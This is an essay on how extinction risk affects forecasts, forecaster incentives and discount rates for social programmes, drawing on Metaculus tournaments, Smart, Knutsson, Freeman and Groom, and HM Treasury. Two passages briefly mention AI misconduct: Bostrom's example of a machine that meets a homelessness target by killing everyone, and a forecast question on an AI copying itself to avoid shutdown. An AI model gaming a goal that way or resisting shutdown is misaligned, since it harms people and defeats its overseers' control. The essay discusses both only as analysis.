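Suppose a question asks how many people a particular disease will kill in a given year. The disease kills a million people a year from 2026 to 2089, and in 2090 a new strain kills the remaining nine billion. Taken at face value, zero deaths in 2091 would count as complete success, and the deaths in 2090 would count as the worst possible result. Nothing Strawson said is a reason to void the question about 2090, because people were still alive to be killed by the disease that year, and voiding it would discard the deaths it was meant to count. The question could instead ask for total deaths from 2026 to 2100, which would be about 9.06 billion and would not fall to zero after everyone had died.

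Near-extinction is a harder case for the view that extinction makes the question meaningless than for the view that takes the question at face value. If three million people survive a catastrophe, "everybody has a home" is still either true or false, and the homelessness rate can still be calculated. The number of homeless people alone could mislead, since it might have fallen sharply even if no survivor had a home.

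Some platforms void questions well before the last person dies, as Metaculus did in its Our World in Data tournament at 5% of peak population, or about 400 million people. Neither presupposition nor arithmetic requires this, since 400 million people can be poor, ill or homeless. In late 2025, a Metaculus question listed beside jzima's on human extinction had a forecast, from 44 people, of a 22% chance that extinction would follow within 20 years if the population fell below 400 million by 2100. If this forecast is right, most of the worlds that fall below the threshold would still have people in them two decades later. A platform may have good practical reasons to leave those worlds out, such as the loss of its data sources, but its forecasts then cover only worlds that avoid a population collapse, rather than all worlds where humanity survives.

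Suppose that digital minds, conscious beings running on computers, have replaced all humans. There would be no homeless humans, but there might be an enormous number of beings who could have problems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that "bachelor" presupposes an adult male, and "homeless" arguably presupposes somebody who needs shelter, so a digital mind might be neither homeless nor housed. "Poverty" could apply more easily, if some digital minds could not afford the computing power they needed, and "suffering" could apply without any change in meaning. A question writer can define "person" to include or exclude such beings, but that choice doesn't determine whether their suffering matters.

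### Would a world without victims be better?

Taking the question at face value does not by itself imply that extinction would be an improvement. Getting from "nobody would be homeless" to "the world would be better" requires a moral premise, such as that fewer homeless people is always better whatever else happens. Most people would reject that premise, but they can still agree that the count would be zero. Voiding the question implies no moral judgment either, since it leaves open whether extinction would be a tragedy.

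*Negative utilitarianism* comes close to supplying the missing premise. It holds that the right act is the one that leaves the least suffering, with no credit for happiness. The philosopher Karl Popper had proposed replacing "the greatest amount of happiness for the greatest number" with "the least amount of avoidable suffering for all". The philosopher R. N. Smart objected in his 1958 paper *Negative Utilitarianism*, which imagined a ruler with a weapon that could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Everyone alive would certainly suffer at some point before dying naturally, so using the weapon would reduce suffering. Negative utilitarianism would therefore make using it the ruler's duty, which Smart thought plainly wicked.

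Smart admitted that the example did not quite refute Popper, who had also endorsed the principles "tolerate the tolerant" and "no tyranny". But Smart thought the usual argument against a benevolent tyranny was that it leads to misery in the long run, which could not happen if humanity were extinct. In his view, anyone who took the reduction of suffering seriously as a basic principle would have to let it override the other two.

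Knutsson (2019) replies that rival theories have the same problem. Traditional utilitarianism tells people to maximise happiness minus suffering. If somebody could kill everyone and replace them with beings whose total wellbeing was slightly higher, the theory implies that this would be right, even if the people killed had been living in a paradise. The replacements could be genetically modified animals or sentient machines.

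| Outcome | Happiness | Suffering | Happiness minus suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity continues | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Everyone dies painlessly and nothing replaces them | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone dies painlessly and sentient machines replace them | 200 | 100 | 100 |

A negative utilitarian would kill everyone and leave the world empty, since an empty world has no suffering, and would consider replacement the worst of the three outcomes. A traditional utilitarian would also kill everyone, but would replace them, and would consider the empty world the worst outcome.

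A defender of either theory can say that such a choice would never come up. Knutsson thinks this defense helps both theories about equally. If only humans died, more wild animals might live and suffer, and nobody would be left to help them. An AI that killed humanity might also spread through space and create vast numbers of new sentient beings. A negative utilitarian therefore has reason to fear extinction by AI, even though they would welcome Smart's painless weapon. Knutsson is also unconvinced by the reply that a good utilitarian would develop a character that keeps them from mass killing. Such a character might be useful, but the killing would still be right under the theory whenever it had the best results.

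Knutsson's argument depends on how bad replacement seems compared with simple destruction. He thinks replacement is worse, because killing to prevent harm is generally easier to justify than killing to create extra happiness. Someone who believes happy lives have value may disagree, since the replacement world at least contains many of them, though Knutsson doubts that positive wellbeing exists. Even if he is right that replacement is worse, he has shown only that Smart's objection is no reason to prefer traditional utilitarianism. A person who thinks people have a right not to be killed can reject both theories.

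### What a target measures

Governments often write targets for social problems in a negative form, such as "no homelessness by 2050". Smart saw an advantage in this kind of principle for politics: people agree more readily about evils than about goods. But a negative target measures the absence of cases, and a case can disappear in several ways. Over a year,

homeless people at the end = homeless people at the start + newly homeless − people who found homes − people who left the area − people who died.

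A city can reduce its number of homeless people towards zero by housing them, by driving them into the next city, or by letting them die on the street. Extinction is the extreme version of letting them die. The number falls in all three cases, so the absence of homelessness is good evidence about people's lives only if the people are still there.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "perverse instantiation" for cases where a machine meets its stated goal in a way its designers would hate. In one of his examples, a machine with the goal of making people smile does so by paralysing their faces. Similarly, a powerful machine with the goal of minimising the number of homeless people could succeed by killing everyone.

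Adding "if humanity survives" would make a forecast clearer, but it would work poorly in a target. Extinction would cancel the target, so a government or machine pursuing only that target would have no reason to prevent extinction. Counting people who have homes, rather than people who lack them, would stop extinction from counting as success, but the number of people with homes can rise in a growing population while homelessness gets worse. A government could avoid both problems by setting a target for the share of people with homes and reporting the number of deaths beside it.

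## What does a forecast leave out when it assumes survival?

A forecast that assumes survival omits the probability of survival. Readers can put it back if somebody has estimated it. For any event A,

P(A) = P(A | survival) × P(survival) + P(A | extinction) × P(extinction),

where the vertical bar means "given". A survival-conditional forecast is P(A | survival) and nothing else. To get from there to P(A), a reader needs the probability of survival, and also a decision about whether A counts as true when nobody is alive. That decision depends on the wording of the question, so forecasting skill doesn't help with it.

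### One set of beliefs, three percentages

The Our World in Data tournament provides numbers for the whole formula. Let A be the event that fewer than 500 million people live on $10 a day or less in 2122. Metaculus' professional forecasters gave A a 44% chance on a question that excluded extinction, and they gave a 16% chance that the population would be below 500 million. If we treat that 16% as the probability of extinction, the probability of survival is 84%, and there are three possible outcomes.

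| Outcome in 2122 | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity survives and fewer than 500 million people are poor | 0.84 × 0.44 | 37% |
| Humanity survives and at least 500 million people are poor | 0.84 × 0.56 | 47% |
| Humanity has died out, or nearly so | 1 − 0.84 | 16% |

Someone who assumes survival ignores the last row, the 16% chance of extinction, and gets 37 ÷ (37 + 47), or 44%. The chance that humanity both survives and reduces poverty this far is 37%. Taken literally, the question also counts extinction as low poverty, because no one would be left to be poor, so the answer is 37% + 16%, or 53%. A newspaper could print any of the three as "the chance of low poverty in 2122" without misreporting the forecasters' beliefs.

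The 16% only approximates the probability that Metaculus would void the poverty question. It leaves out an economic collapse that most people survive, and a population crash in 2040 followed by a recovery before 2122. But the exact probability doesn't matter much here. If the true probability of voiding were 10%, the chance of surviving with low poverty would be 40% and the face-value answer 50%. At 20%, the figures would be 35% and 55%.

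Multiplying figures from a panel adds another error, because the people who are optimistic about survival may also be optimistic about poverty. Suppose one forecaster is certain of survival and gives low poverty a 60% chance, while another gives survival a 60% chance and low poverty a 20% chance if humanity survives. The average answers are 80% for survival and 40% for low poverty, which multiply to 32%. But the first forecaster's probability of survival with low poverty is 60% and the second's is 12%, which average 36%. Metaculus published the median professional's answer to each question, so the 37% has a similar error, though its size is unknown.

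### Which worlds survive

Assuming survival also changes the mix of futures a forecast describes. If AI is the main threat, the remaining futures are mostly those where nobody built dangerously powerful AI, or where somebody did and it went well enough for people to survive. Poverty could be very different in the two cases.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance that nobody will have built transformative AI (AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did) by 2122. In that case everybody survives, and low poverty has a 20% chance. The forecaster gives a 44% chance that transformative AI arrives and humanity survives it, with a 66% chance of low poverty, and a 16% chance that it kills everyone. These numbers are invented, but they give the same 44% as the tournament:

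(0.40 × 0.20 + 0.44 × 0.66) ÷ 0.84 = 44%.

Now suppose the forecaster becomes more worried about AI and moves 24 percentage points from surviving it to dying from it. The probability of survival falls to 60%, and the survival-conditional forecast becomes

(0.40 × 0.20 + 0.20 × 0.66) ÷ 0.60 = 35%.

The survival-conditional forecast fell from 44% to 35% even though the forecaster had learned nothing about poverty. It fell because worlds without transformative AI, where poverty is more persistent, now make up two thirds of the surviving worlds instead of just under half. The same change of mind raised the face-value forecast from 53% to 61%. A survival-conditional forecast therefore still depends on views about extinction, though its name might suggest otherwise.

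The tournament comments contain real examples of this selection. On trust in government, the professionals thought that trust could be quite high in 2122 if societies had got that far without major negative events. On poverty in 2052, they described three main scenarios: present trends continue, smarter-than-human AI eliminates poverty, or the rich and powerful capture the benefits of AI and poverty worsens for most people. Survival doesn't rule out the last of these, so "given survival" doesn't mean "given that AI went well". Commenting on the cost of genome sequencing, the professionals were also confident that AGI would have existed for decades by 2122. Most of their surviving worlds are therefore ones where humanity has lived through AGI, a larger share than in the invented example.

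For the same reason, a survival-conditional forecast doesn't predict what would happen if somebody prevented extinction. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar problem with face masks. A forecaster might expect more COVID-19 deaths in a country that requires masks than in one that doesn't, while believing that masks save lives, because governments are more likely to require them when the epidemic is bad. In the invented example with a 16% extinction risk, the survival-conditional forecast gives a 44% chance of low poverty. That chance would be 20% if governments prevented extinction by stopping transformative AI altogether, and 48% if engineers made the technology safe.

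### What a forecaster gains by being honest

The formula needs an honest estimate of the probability of extinction, but the usual way of paying forecasters doesn't reward one. Suppose a platform asks whether humanity will die out by 2100. It promises each forecaster $100 × (1 − q²) if humanity survives and $100 × (1 − (1 − q)²) if it doesn't, where q is the forecaster's stated probability of extinction. This is a version of the Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy based on squared errors. One forecaster believes the probability is 10%.

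| Stated probability | Expected payment if humanity survives | Expected payment if it dies out | Total on paper | Total anyone can collect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 × $99 = $89.10 | 0.1 × $19 = $1.90 | $91.00 | $89.10 |
| 0% | 0.9 × $100 = $90.00 | 0.1 × $0 = $0 | $90.00 | $90.00 |

An honest forecast of extinction risk has an expected payment one dollar higher than a forecast of zero. But $1.90 of the honest forecaster's expected payment would arrive after everyone was dead. Without that money, a forecast of zero has the highest expected payment, even if the forecaster thinks extinction is 90% likely.

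The same argument applies to questions about poverty or disease. The calculation of the best answer under each resolution rule (face value, voiding or a default of "No") assumed that forecasters care about their scores even in futures where they are dead. If they care only about rewards they can collect, the extinction term disappears under every rule, and the best answer is always the probability conditional on survival. Even if a platform's rules counted extinction as zero poverty, a forecaster who wanted the prize should say 44%, not 53%.

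It is unclear how much this distorts real forecasts. In the example, the forecaster gains only 90 cents by lying, and a mild preference for honesty would outweigh that. Few people forecasting for 2100 or 2122 expect to collect a reward even if humanity survives. The weak reward for effort may be a bigger problem, since someone who spends a month finding out whether the risk is 1% or 10% earns nothing for it. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Tetlock et al., 2022) argues that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to such questions because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good short-term proxies are hard to find.

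### Paying people before the answer is known

Researchers have proposed several ways to reward forecasters without waiting for 2100. In *reciprocal scoring*, which Karger and colleagues developed, an organiser splits forecasters with strong records into two teams and asks each person to predict the other team's median forecast. Closer predictions earn larger prizes. If everyone expects the other team to work hard and report honestly, their best strategy is to do the same.

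But people could also agree on a lazy answer. In an example from Karger and colleagues, three forecasters estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win only if their answers match. They could all say zero, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious modelling, and in each case nobody would gain by changing their answer alone. If the others know that at least one of the three always does the modelling, only the 500 million answer remains stable.

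To test reciprocal scoring, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people recruited online to forecast ten quantities for 30 June 2021, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. They told one group that the most accurate forecasters would win $100. They told the reciprocal-scoring group that the prize would go to those whose forecasts came closest to those of a panel of superforecasters. A control group had a lottery that didn't reward accuracy. On the main measure, where lower is better, the median score was −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the reciprocal-scoring group and −0.34 for the control group. The difference between the first two was well within chance. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, the reciprocal-scoring group did slightly but significantly worse than the accuracy group (−0.51 against −0.61).

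This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people try harder than no incentive. It is weaker evidence about extinction, since every question in the experiment resolved within four weeks and most had recent, publicly available data. When people disagree about the fundamentals, guessing what others think is a different task from guessing the truth. Karger and colleagues model a forecaster who cares about both and so reports a weighted average of the two. Someone who believes extinction has a 20% chance, expects the other team to say 1% and gives the two aims equal weight would report 10.5%.

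Karger and colleagues argue that forecasters with proven records have little reason to expect bias from one another. That works for next month's oil price, but nobody has a record on human extinction. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which used reciprocal scoring for its long-range questions, experts and superforecasters differed about eightfold on the risk of extinction from AI. Karger and colleagues also acknowledge that people may ignore evidence they think the other team hasn't seen, or collude with a friend on the other team. They suggest large teams and anonymity as protection.

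A *self-resolving prediction market* uses the last forecast in place of the actual outcome. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes a version in which people arrive one at a time, see all earlier forecasts and add their own. After each forecast, the market has a fixed chance of closing. The organiser pays people according to how much closer they moved the forecast to the final one. If the previous forecast was 10%, someone who says 5% makes money if the market ends at 4% and loses money if it ends at 20%. The last few people get a flat fee because they are too close to the end to be scored fairly.

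The reasoning is that the final forecaster has seen everybody else's forecasts and so knows more than any of them. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is then an equilibrium, so nobody gains by lying if the others are honest. Among other things, the proof requires that everybody start from the same prior beliefs and have separate pieces of evidence. Disputes about AI do not appear to meet these conditions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's project with 22 people who disagreed about AI, the median sceptic spent 80 hours over eight weeks and the median concerned participant spent 31. Yet the concerned group's probability of catastrophe fell only from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' hardly moved. People who shared a prior and exchanged their evidence should have ended much closer together.

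*Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) also assumes that traders don't care about the outcome and that their predictions don't affect it. Both assumptions would be harder to defend in an extinction market, particularly if a high price persuaded a government to act. There is also little practical evidence. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) discusses a market on whether scientific findings would replicate, which got 75% of the outcomes right. Its organisers settled it at the final prices because the replications took too long. But the traders had expected a normal market, so the result doesn't show that people would forecast well if they knew the final price would determine their payouts. *Evidence Markets* (2026) describes a newer design, in which the evidence that participants submit settles the market. Outsiders can inspect that evidence, though people could still disagree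 about what it implies for 2100.

### Questions that resolve by 2030

Organisers can also ask questions that will be settled soon enough to score, and choose those whose answers would change people's minds about extinction. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about early signs of danger and turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight skilled forecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100. The researchers combined these estimates to measure how much of a forecaster's uncertainty about extinction each answer would remove on average. A question about an alarming event rates low if the event almost certainly won't happen.

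Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. The best of them was about AI systems taking away people's basic freedoms, for example by freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for more than a year, but it removed only 3.55% of the uncertainty. The best question with any resolution date, about AI causing large-scale deaths by 2050 while the response fails, removed 6.34%, while the best popular question removed 0.28%. All these figures come from eight people, who often made their judgments in less than a minute.

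The Forecasting Research Institute's project with sceptics and concerned participants found something similar. One of its strongest questions for 2030 was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. The institute expected the answer to one of the top questions to close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups, or roughly one percentage point out of 20, because most of their disagreement was about what happens after 2030. Short-term questions can show who understands AI progress better, but someone still has to judge how much a good record on questions about 2030 should count towards a forecast for 2100, and no platform can score that judgment in time.

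### Reading the risk from interest rates

A person who expects extinction can profit from being right only by getting money early. Borrowing makes this possible, because the borrower spends now and repays only if the world survives. If enough people expected extinction, they would save less and borrow more, and interest rates would rise.

Suppose lenders want a return of 2% a year after inflation in a safe world. If there is a 1.05% chance each year that nobody will be alive to collect, equivalent to 10% over a decade, they need a promised return r such that (1 + r) × (1 − 0.0105) = 1.02, which gives r = 3.1%. That risk would therefore add about one percentage point to interest rates. The tournament superforecasters' average of 0.005% a year would add about 0.005 points, too little to detect.

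Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) show in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that real interest rates (rates after inflation) should rise if investors expect AI to kill everyone, but also if they expect it to make everyone rich, because people who will be rich later have less reason to save now. In an earlier post, they pointed out that 30- to 50-year real rates were low and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely to arrive within that period or markets were badly wrong.

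Interest rates are an appealing source of evidence because bond traders risk real money and collect it long before 2100. But a high rate could reflect expectations of either extinction or abundance, so it could not supply the missing term in the formula. The direction of AI's effect on rates is also disputed. Andrews and Farboodi found in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* that long-term US bond yields usually fell around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) puts the combined fall at 1.5 percentage points, but reports that yields rose by about 0.1 points around a typical release of a model that anyone could download. With both kinds of release included, the total effect was hard to distinguish from zero.

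A 2026 model by the economist Caleb Maresca also undermines the theory. In the abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), a podcast recorded in March, Halperin discussed why interest rates still did not reflect Silicon Valley's growth expectations. Economists have not abandoned the theory. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) cite it in a paper on AI and the level of interest rates. For now, though, low rates are weak evidence that investors consider extinction unlikely, and a rise would be ambiguous.

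### What official projections assume

Most readers get their long-range figures from official bodies rather than forecasting platforms. Metaculus notes that traditional sources often leave out existential risks and the possibility of a sudden technological transformation. The methods behind three of the best-known sets of projections explain why.

The United Nations' *World Population Prospects* starts with each country's population by age and sex, then projects births, deaths and migration. Its uncertainty ranges come largely from records of how fertility and mortality have varied. No country in those records lost its whole population, so the method cannot project extinction.

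In 2024, the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research centre at the University of Washington, published forecasts of disease and death to 2050. The main scenario extends past trends, and the alternatives suppose that particular risks, such as smoking or unsafe water, disappear. All of these scenarios assume that humanity survives. World Bank projections of poverty generally apply forecasts of economic growth to household incomes reported in surveys, so they make the same assumption.

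These projections assume that the future will develop roughly as the past did, which is a narrower condition than survival. In the invented example, that is close to assuming a world without transformative AI, where low poverty had a 20% chance, compared with 44% across all surviving worlds. Multiplying a World Bank projection by the probability of survival would correct for extinction but still leave out the futures in which AI ends poverty or entrenches it. On most estimates, this omission hardly matters for a projection to 2030, but it could make one to 2100 much too high or much too low.

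Population forecasts show the difference. Metaculus' professional forecasters expected the population in 2052 to be between 9 billion and the UN's medium projection of 9.79 billion, mainly because they thought faster economic growth would reduce birth rates. They also saw a significant chance that nuclear war, AI or other new technologies would cause a dramatic fall in population. For 2122, they consulted projections from the UN and the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation and added their own guesses about catastrophes. In late 2025, the forecast on a separate Metaculus question was a 33% chance that the population would fall by at least 10% within some five-year period before 2100. Gradual changes in births and deaths would almost never cause such a fall.

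In June 2025 the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas published a chart that includes human extinction. The chart, in Wynne and Derr's *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, shows four paths for US GDP per person up to 2050. One continues the historical growth of about 1.9% a year. Another adds 0.3 percentage points to annual growth for a decade. In a third, machines learn to produce everything and GDP per person rises steeply. The fourth, labelled "extinction", falls to zero, as Moneywise's *Viral Dallas Fed chart shows 3 possible AI futures* describes. Thornhill remarked in *Who's right about AI* that central banks rarely model the economic impact of human extinction.

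The chart shows extreme outcomes more openly than most official projections do, but it contains no probabilities. Wynne and Derr write that there is little empirical evidence for putting much weight on either extreme, and they consider the extra 0.3 points of annual growth more reasonable. But even a small weight on extinction can change the average. Ten years of the extra growth would leave output per person about 3% higher in 2050. If extinction counts as zero output, a 3% chance of it by 2050 would cancel the whole gain. The tournament's AI experts put the chance of AI leaving fewer than 5,000 people by then at 1.1%, which would cancel over a third of the gain. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.03% would make almost no difference.

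Later economic scenarios have generally not followed the Dallas Fed's example. In a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026) present three scenarios for AI and the US economy up to 2030. In the mildest, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth. The one they call "extreme" is a scenario of extremely rapid growth, in which GDP rises by 15% a year.

### Reporting both parts

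A forecaster can avoid most of these problems by publishing the forecast that assumes survival and the probability of survival separately. For the tournament, the report could read: "If humanity avoids extinction and economic collapse, there is a 44% chance that fewer than 500 million people will live on $10 a day or less in 2122. We put the chance of a world population below 500 million at 16%." Readers could then work out the 37% or the 53%, whichever they wanted.

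A single combined number can move in a misleading direction. When the invented forecaster became more worried about AI, the face-value chance of low poverty rose from 53% to 61%, which looks like progress against poverty. Separate figures would have shown that both the chance of survival and the chance of low poverty given survival fell.

A platform can check a poverty forecaster's record on nearer dates, but for extinction it has to rely on something like reciprocal scoring, and it should tell readers which method it used. The same people should answer both questions, so that the platform can multiply each person's probabilities before averaging them. Forecasters who expect AI to matter should say how likely they think transformative AI is if humanity survives. Official bodies that don't want to estimate the risk of extinction could at least state beside their projections that they assume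 no global catastrophe and no transformation by AI.

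## How much should extinction risk reduce the value of a social programme's future benefits?

A social programme can help only people who are alive, so a government or charity has a reason to discount the programme's later benefits by the chance that humanity will have died out before they arrive. At the yearly hazard rates implied by the 2022 tournament's forecasts of extinction from AI, a benefit 40 years away loses under 2% of its value. At 1% a year, close to the rate implied by the Anthropic researcher's estimate, it loses a third.

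### The Ramsey rule

Economists convert future benefits into present ones with a discount rate, the yearly percentage by which a future benefit counts for less than the same benefit today. If the rate is r, £100 in t years has a present value of £100 ÷ (1 + r)^t. The usual formula for r goes back to a 1928 paper by the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), which supplements the UK government's manual for judging public projects, the Green Book, uses this version:

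r = δ + μg + L.

δ (delta) is *pure time preference*, or impatience, which is how much less a benefit counts merely because it comes later. The growth rate of consumption per person is g, and μ (mu) measures how fast extra money loses its value as people get richer. If μ is 1, an extra pound does half as much good for someone who is twice as rich. The product μg lowers the value of future money because future people will probably be better off. L is an allowance for catastrophes.

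Many philosophers and some economists, including Ramsey, have argued that δ should be zero because a person's suffering matters as much in 2066 as it does now. But Mintz-Woo (2019) points out in *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk* that Ramsey's argument assumed people know what will happen. Somebody who cares equally about every generation can still discount for the chance that a generation will never exist. Mintz-Woo compares this to a coin toss that pays £10 on heads and nothing on tails. The toss is worth £5 on average, although it never pays £5. Similarly, if there is a 90% chance that anyone will exist to receive a benefit, that benefit is worth 90% of its full value today, even though the people who would receive it matter as much as anybody else.

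With a constant hazard rate h, and a rate r that covers every other reason for discounting, the present value of a benefit B is

B × (1 − h)^t ÷ (1 + r)^t.

For small rates, this is almost the same as adding h to r.

The formula gives the right answer only if B is a forecast that assumes humanity survives. Suppose a charity expects its programme to help a million people in 2066 if humanity survives, and thinks survival is 90% likely. It can multiply the million by 0.9 to get 900,000. If it starts instead from a forecast of 900,000 that already includes the extinction risk, multiplying by 0.9 counts that risk twice.

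### Stern's rate and the Treasury's

The best-known discount rate for extinction risk comes from the Stern Review, Nicholas Stern's 2006 report for the UK government on the economics of climate change. Stern rejected impatience as a reason to discount and set δ at 0.1% a year, purely for the chance of extinction. This implies a 9.5% chance of extinction over a century (1 − 0.999^100 = 0.095). Stern's annual rate is 20 times the rate implied by the tournament superforecasters' estimate for AI alone, and about a tenth of the rate implied by the Anthropic researcher's.

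In the February 2026 edition of its guidance, HM Treasury set L at 1%, ten times Stern's allowance. With δ at 0.5%, μ at 1 and g at 2%, the total came to 3.5% a year for the first 30 years. Officials used 3% for years 31 to 75 and 2.5% for years 76 to 125. If a project's effects lasted more than 50 years, they also had to repeat the calculation, keeping L but removing δ, because Stern had argued that impatience could not justify large, irreversible transfers of wealth from future people to present ones.

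HM Treasury described L as an allowance for unpredictable risks that project evaluations normally leave out, such as disruption from natural disasters. L also included a small premium because public projects tend to pay off most when people are already doing well. It is therefore not an official estimate of extinction risk. If it were, its rate of 1% a year would imply a 63% chance of humanity dying out within a century.

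L mattered most for health. HM Treasury left out the μg term when discounting health benefits, on the grounds that an extra year of life is worth as much to a rich person as to a poor one. That left a discount rate of 1.5%, two thirds of which was L. At that rate, a year of life saved 30 years from now counted for 64% of one saved today. If L had been Stern's 0.1% instead of 1%, it would have counted for 84%.

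In December 2025, after several organisations complained about the Green Book's approach, the Treasury asked the economists Mark Freeman and Ben Groom to review it. CETEx, in its submission *Response to the UK Government review of discounting in the Green Book*, asked for δ to be zero so that the government would not discount future generations. In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, Freeman and Groom (2026) kept δ at 0.5%, citing the best available evidence and expert opinion, and changed most of the other terms.

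| Term | HM Treasury, February 2026 | Freeman and Groom, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference, δ | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Falling value of extra money, μ | 1 | 1.25 |
| Growth in consumption per person, g | 2% | 1.5% |
| Rare economic disasters | No separate term | −0.5% |
| L | 1% | 1% |
| Rate for the first 30 years | 3.5% | 3% |

The figures in the last column add up to 2.875%. Without L, they add up to 1.875%, which Freeman and Groom rounded to 2% after comparing it with government bond yields, a survey and other countries' guidelines.

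L stayed at 1%, but its meaning changed. According to Freeman and Groom, the Treasury's 1% had combined existential risk, individual mortality and the risk of projects becoming obsolete, "each in unspecified quantities". They recommended justifying the 1% entirely as a premium for projects whose benefits rise and fall with the economy. A new railway, for instance, probably carries more passengers in a boom, when an extra pound matters less. This leaves the formula with no term for extinction risk.

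Disasters now appear in the formula with a minus sign because Freeman and Groom had in mind deep recessions and other severe shocks that leave people alive but much poorer. Such people would need help more than people do today, so the possibility of a disaster makes future benefits more valuable and lowers the discount rate. Extinction raises the rate because it leaves nobody to help. Someone who worries that AI could cause either an economic collapse or extinction would therefore have to estimate the two risks separately.

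For projects that protect society against severe disasters, such as pandemic preparation, Freeman and Groom recommended a discount rate of 1.5%. A benefit of £100 in 30 years is worth £36 today at the old rate of 3.5%, £41 at 3% and £64 at 1.5%.

The government cut the main rate to 3% in its October 2026 Budget. The University of York (2026), where Freeman works, reported that ministers had accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and another five in part. The cut alone does not show what L stands for, because the total would be 3% on either interpretation. If L is only a premium for economic ups and downs, anyone who wants to allow for extinction has to add a separate rate for it. Stern's 0.1% would lower the £41 to £40, and a hazard rate of 1% would lower it to about £30.

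### Events that make a policy pointless

Extinction is one of several events that could stop a programme from producing further benefits. Mintz-Woo argues that a discount rate can account for any such event that meets two conditions. First, the event must be outside the model used to evaluate the policy, and the policy must not affect its probability. Second, once the event has happened, the rest of the future must be equally good or bad whichever policy people chose.

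Suppose a policy would produce 10 units of wellbeing in 2066 if humanity survives, which is 90% likely. Let x be the value of a world in which humanity is extinct. The policy's expected value is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × x, and the expected value of doing nothing is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × x. The difference is 9, whatever x is. An analyst can therefore compare the two without deciding whether a world without humanity has zero, negative or undefinable value. Mintz-Woo thinks this is the main advantage of using a discount rate.

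Mintz-Woo's own example is climate policy. Extinction gets Stern's 0.1% a year. Two other possibilities each get about 0.01%: that people leave Earth for other planets, and that they stay but live in some way that climate policy no longer affects, for example under domes. The total is 0.12%. (Mintz-Woo also gives 0.42% as the rate for somebody who thinks extinction by 2100 is as likely as not. That looks like a slip, since even odds over the 81 years from 2019 would require about 0.85% a year.)

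A plague doesn't meet the conditions, even if climate policy has no effect on its probability. The number of victims would depend on the size of the population, which earlier policies could have changed. Because the outcome can differ between policies, the plague has to be included in the model itself.

For a programme against poverty, the most important possibility to consider besides extinction may be that AI makes everybody rich. If that happened in 2050, a scheme to raise poor people's incomes in 2066 would achieve little. Suppose the chance of this is 1% a year and the chance of extinction is 0.1% a year. A benefit due in 40 years keeps 96% of its value after allowing for extinction alone, but only 64% after allowing for both. In 2019, Mintz-Woo treated the possibility of AI freeing people from physical limits as negligible, because experts had so often wrongly predicted human-level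 AI within 15 to 25 years. That judgment is much harder to defend now, though Mintz-Woo did allow that rapid technological progress could make such events matter more than extinction.

Less extreme growth affects the discount rate through the μg term instead. With Freeman and Groom's μ of 1.25, raising growth from 1.5% to 5% a year would raise μg from about 1.9% to 6.25%, which would reduce the value of future income far more than a 1% hazard rate would. This reduction would apply only if the programme's beneficiaries shared in the growth, which is doubtful for many of the world's poorest people.

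Philosophers have objected to putting any of these probabilities into a discount rate. Derek Parfit thought it would misrepresent people's moral views by making distant harms seem less important when they were only less likely. John Broome would prefer analysts to list each possible future with its probability and value, so that readers could see their assumptions. Mintz-Woo thinks a full list would be ideal but impractical, and that it is enough for analysts to remember what the rate stands for. This seems optimistic, because the Treasury set L at 1% for years without stating how much of it was for extinction.

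Broome also argues that discounting makes a harm's importance depend absurdly on when somebody judges it. A Roman who discounted the future could have concluded that Caesar's wars were worse than the World Wars, even knowing how many people would die in each. Mintz-Woo replies that the Roman could not have known this. The example is also less troubling at a low discount rate. At 0.1% a year, a death 2,000 years away counts for about 14% of a death today, so a war that distant would still count as worse if it killed more than about seven times as many people. At 1% a year, the same death would count for almost nothing.

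### How much value is lost

The table shows how different hazard rates affect the value of a one-time benefit and an annual one. The first two columns of results apply no other discounting. The last column uses a 2% discount rate and gives the value of a permanent annual benefit, starting next year, as a multiple of one year's benefit.

| Yearly hazard rate | Value left after 10 years | Value left after 40 years | Value of a permanent yearly benefit |
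|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 50 years' benefit |
| 0.1% | 99% | 96% | 48 years' benefit |
| 1% | 90% | 67% | 33 years' benefit |
| 5% | 60% | 13% | 14 years' benefit |

The last column is the sum of (1 − h)^t ÷ (1 + r)^t over all future years, which equals (1 − h) ÷ (r + h). For a hazard rate of 1%, that is 0.99 ÷ 0.03, or 33.

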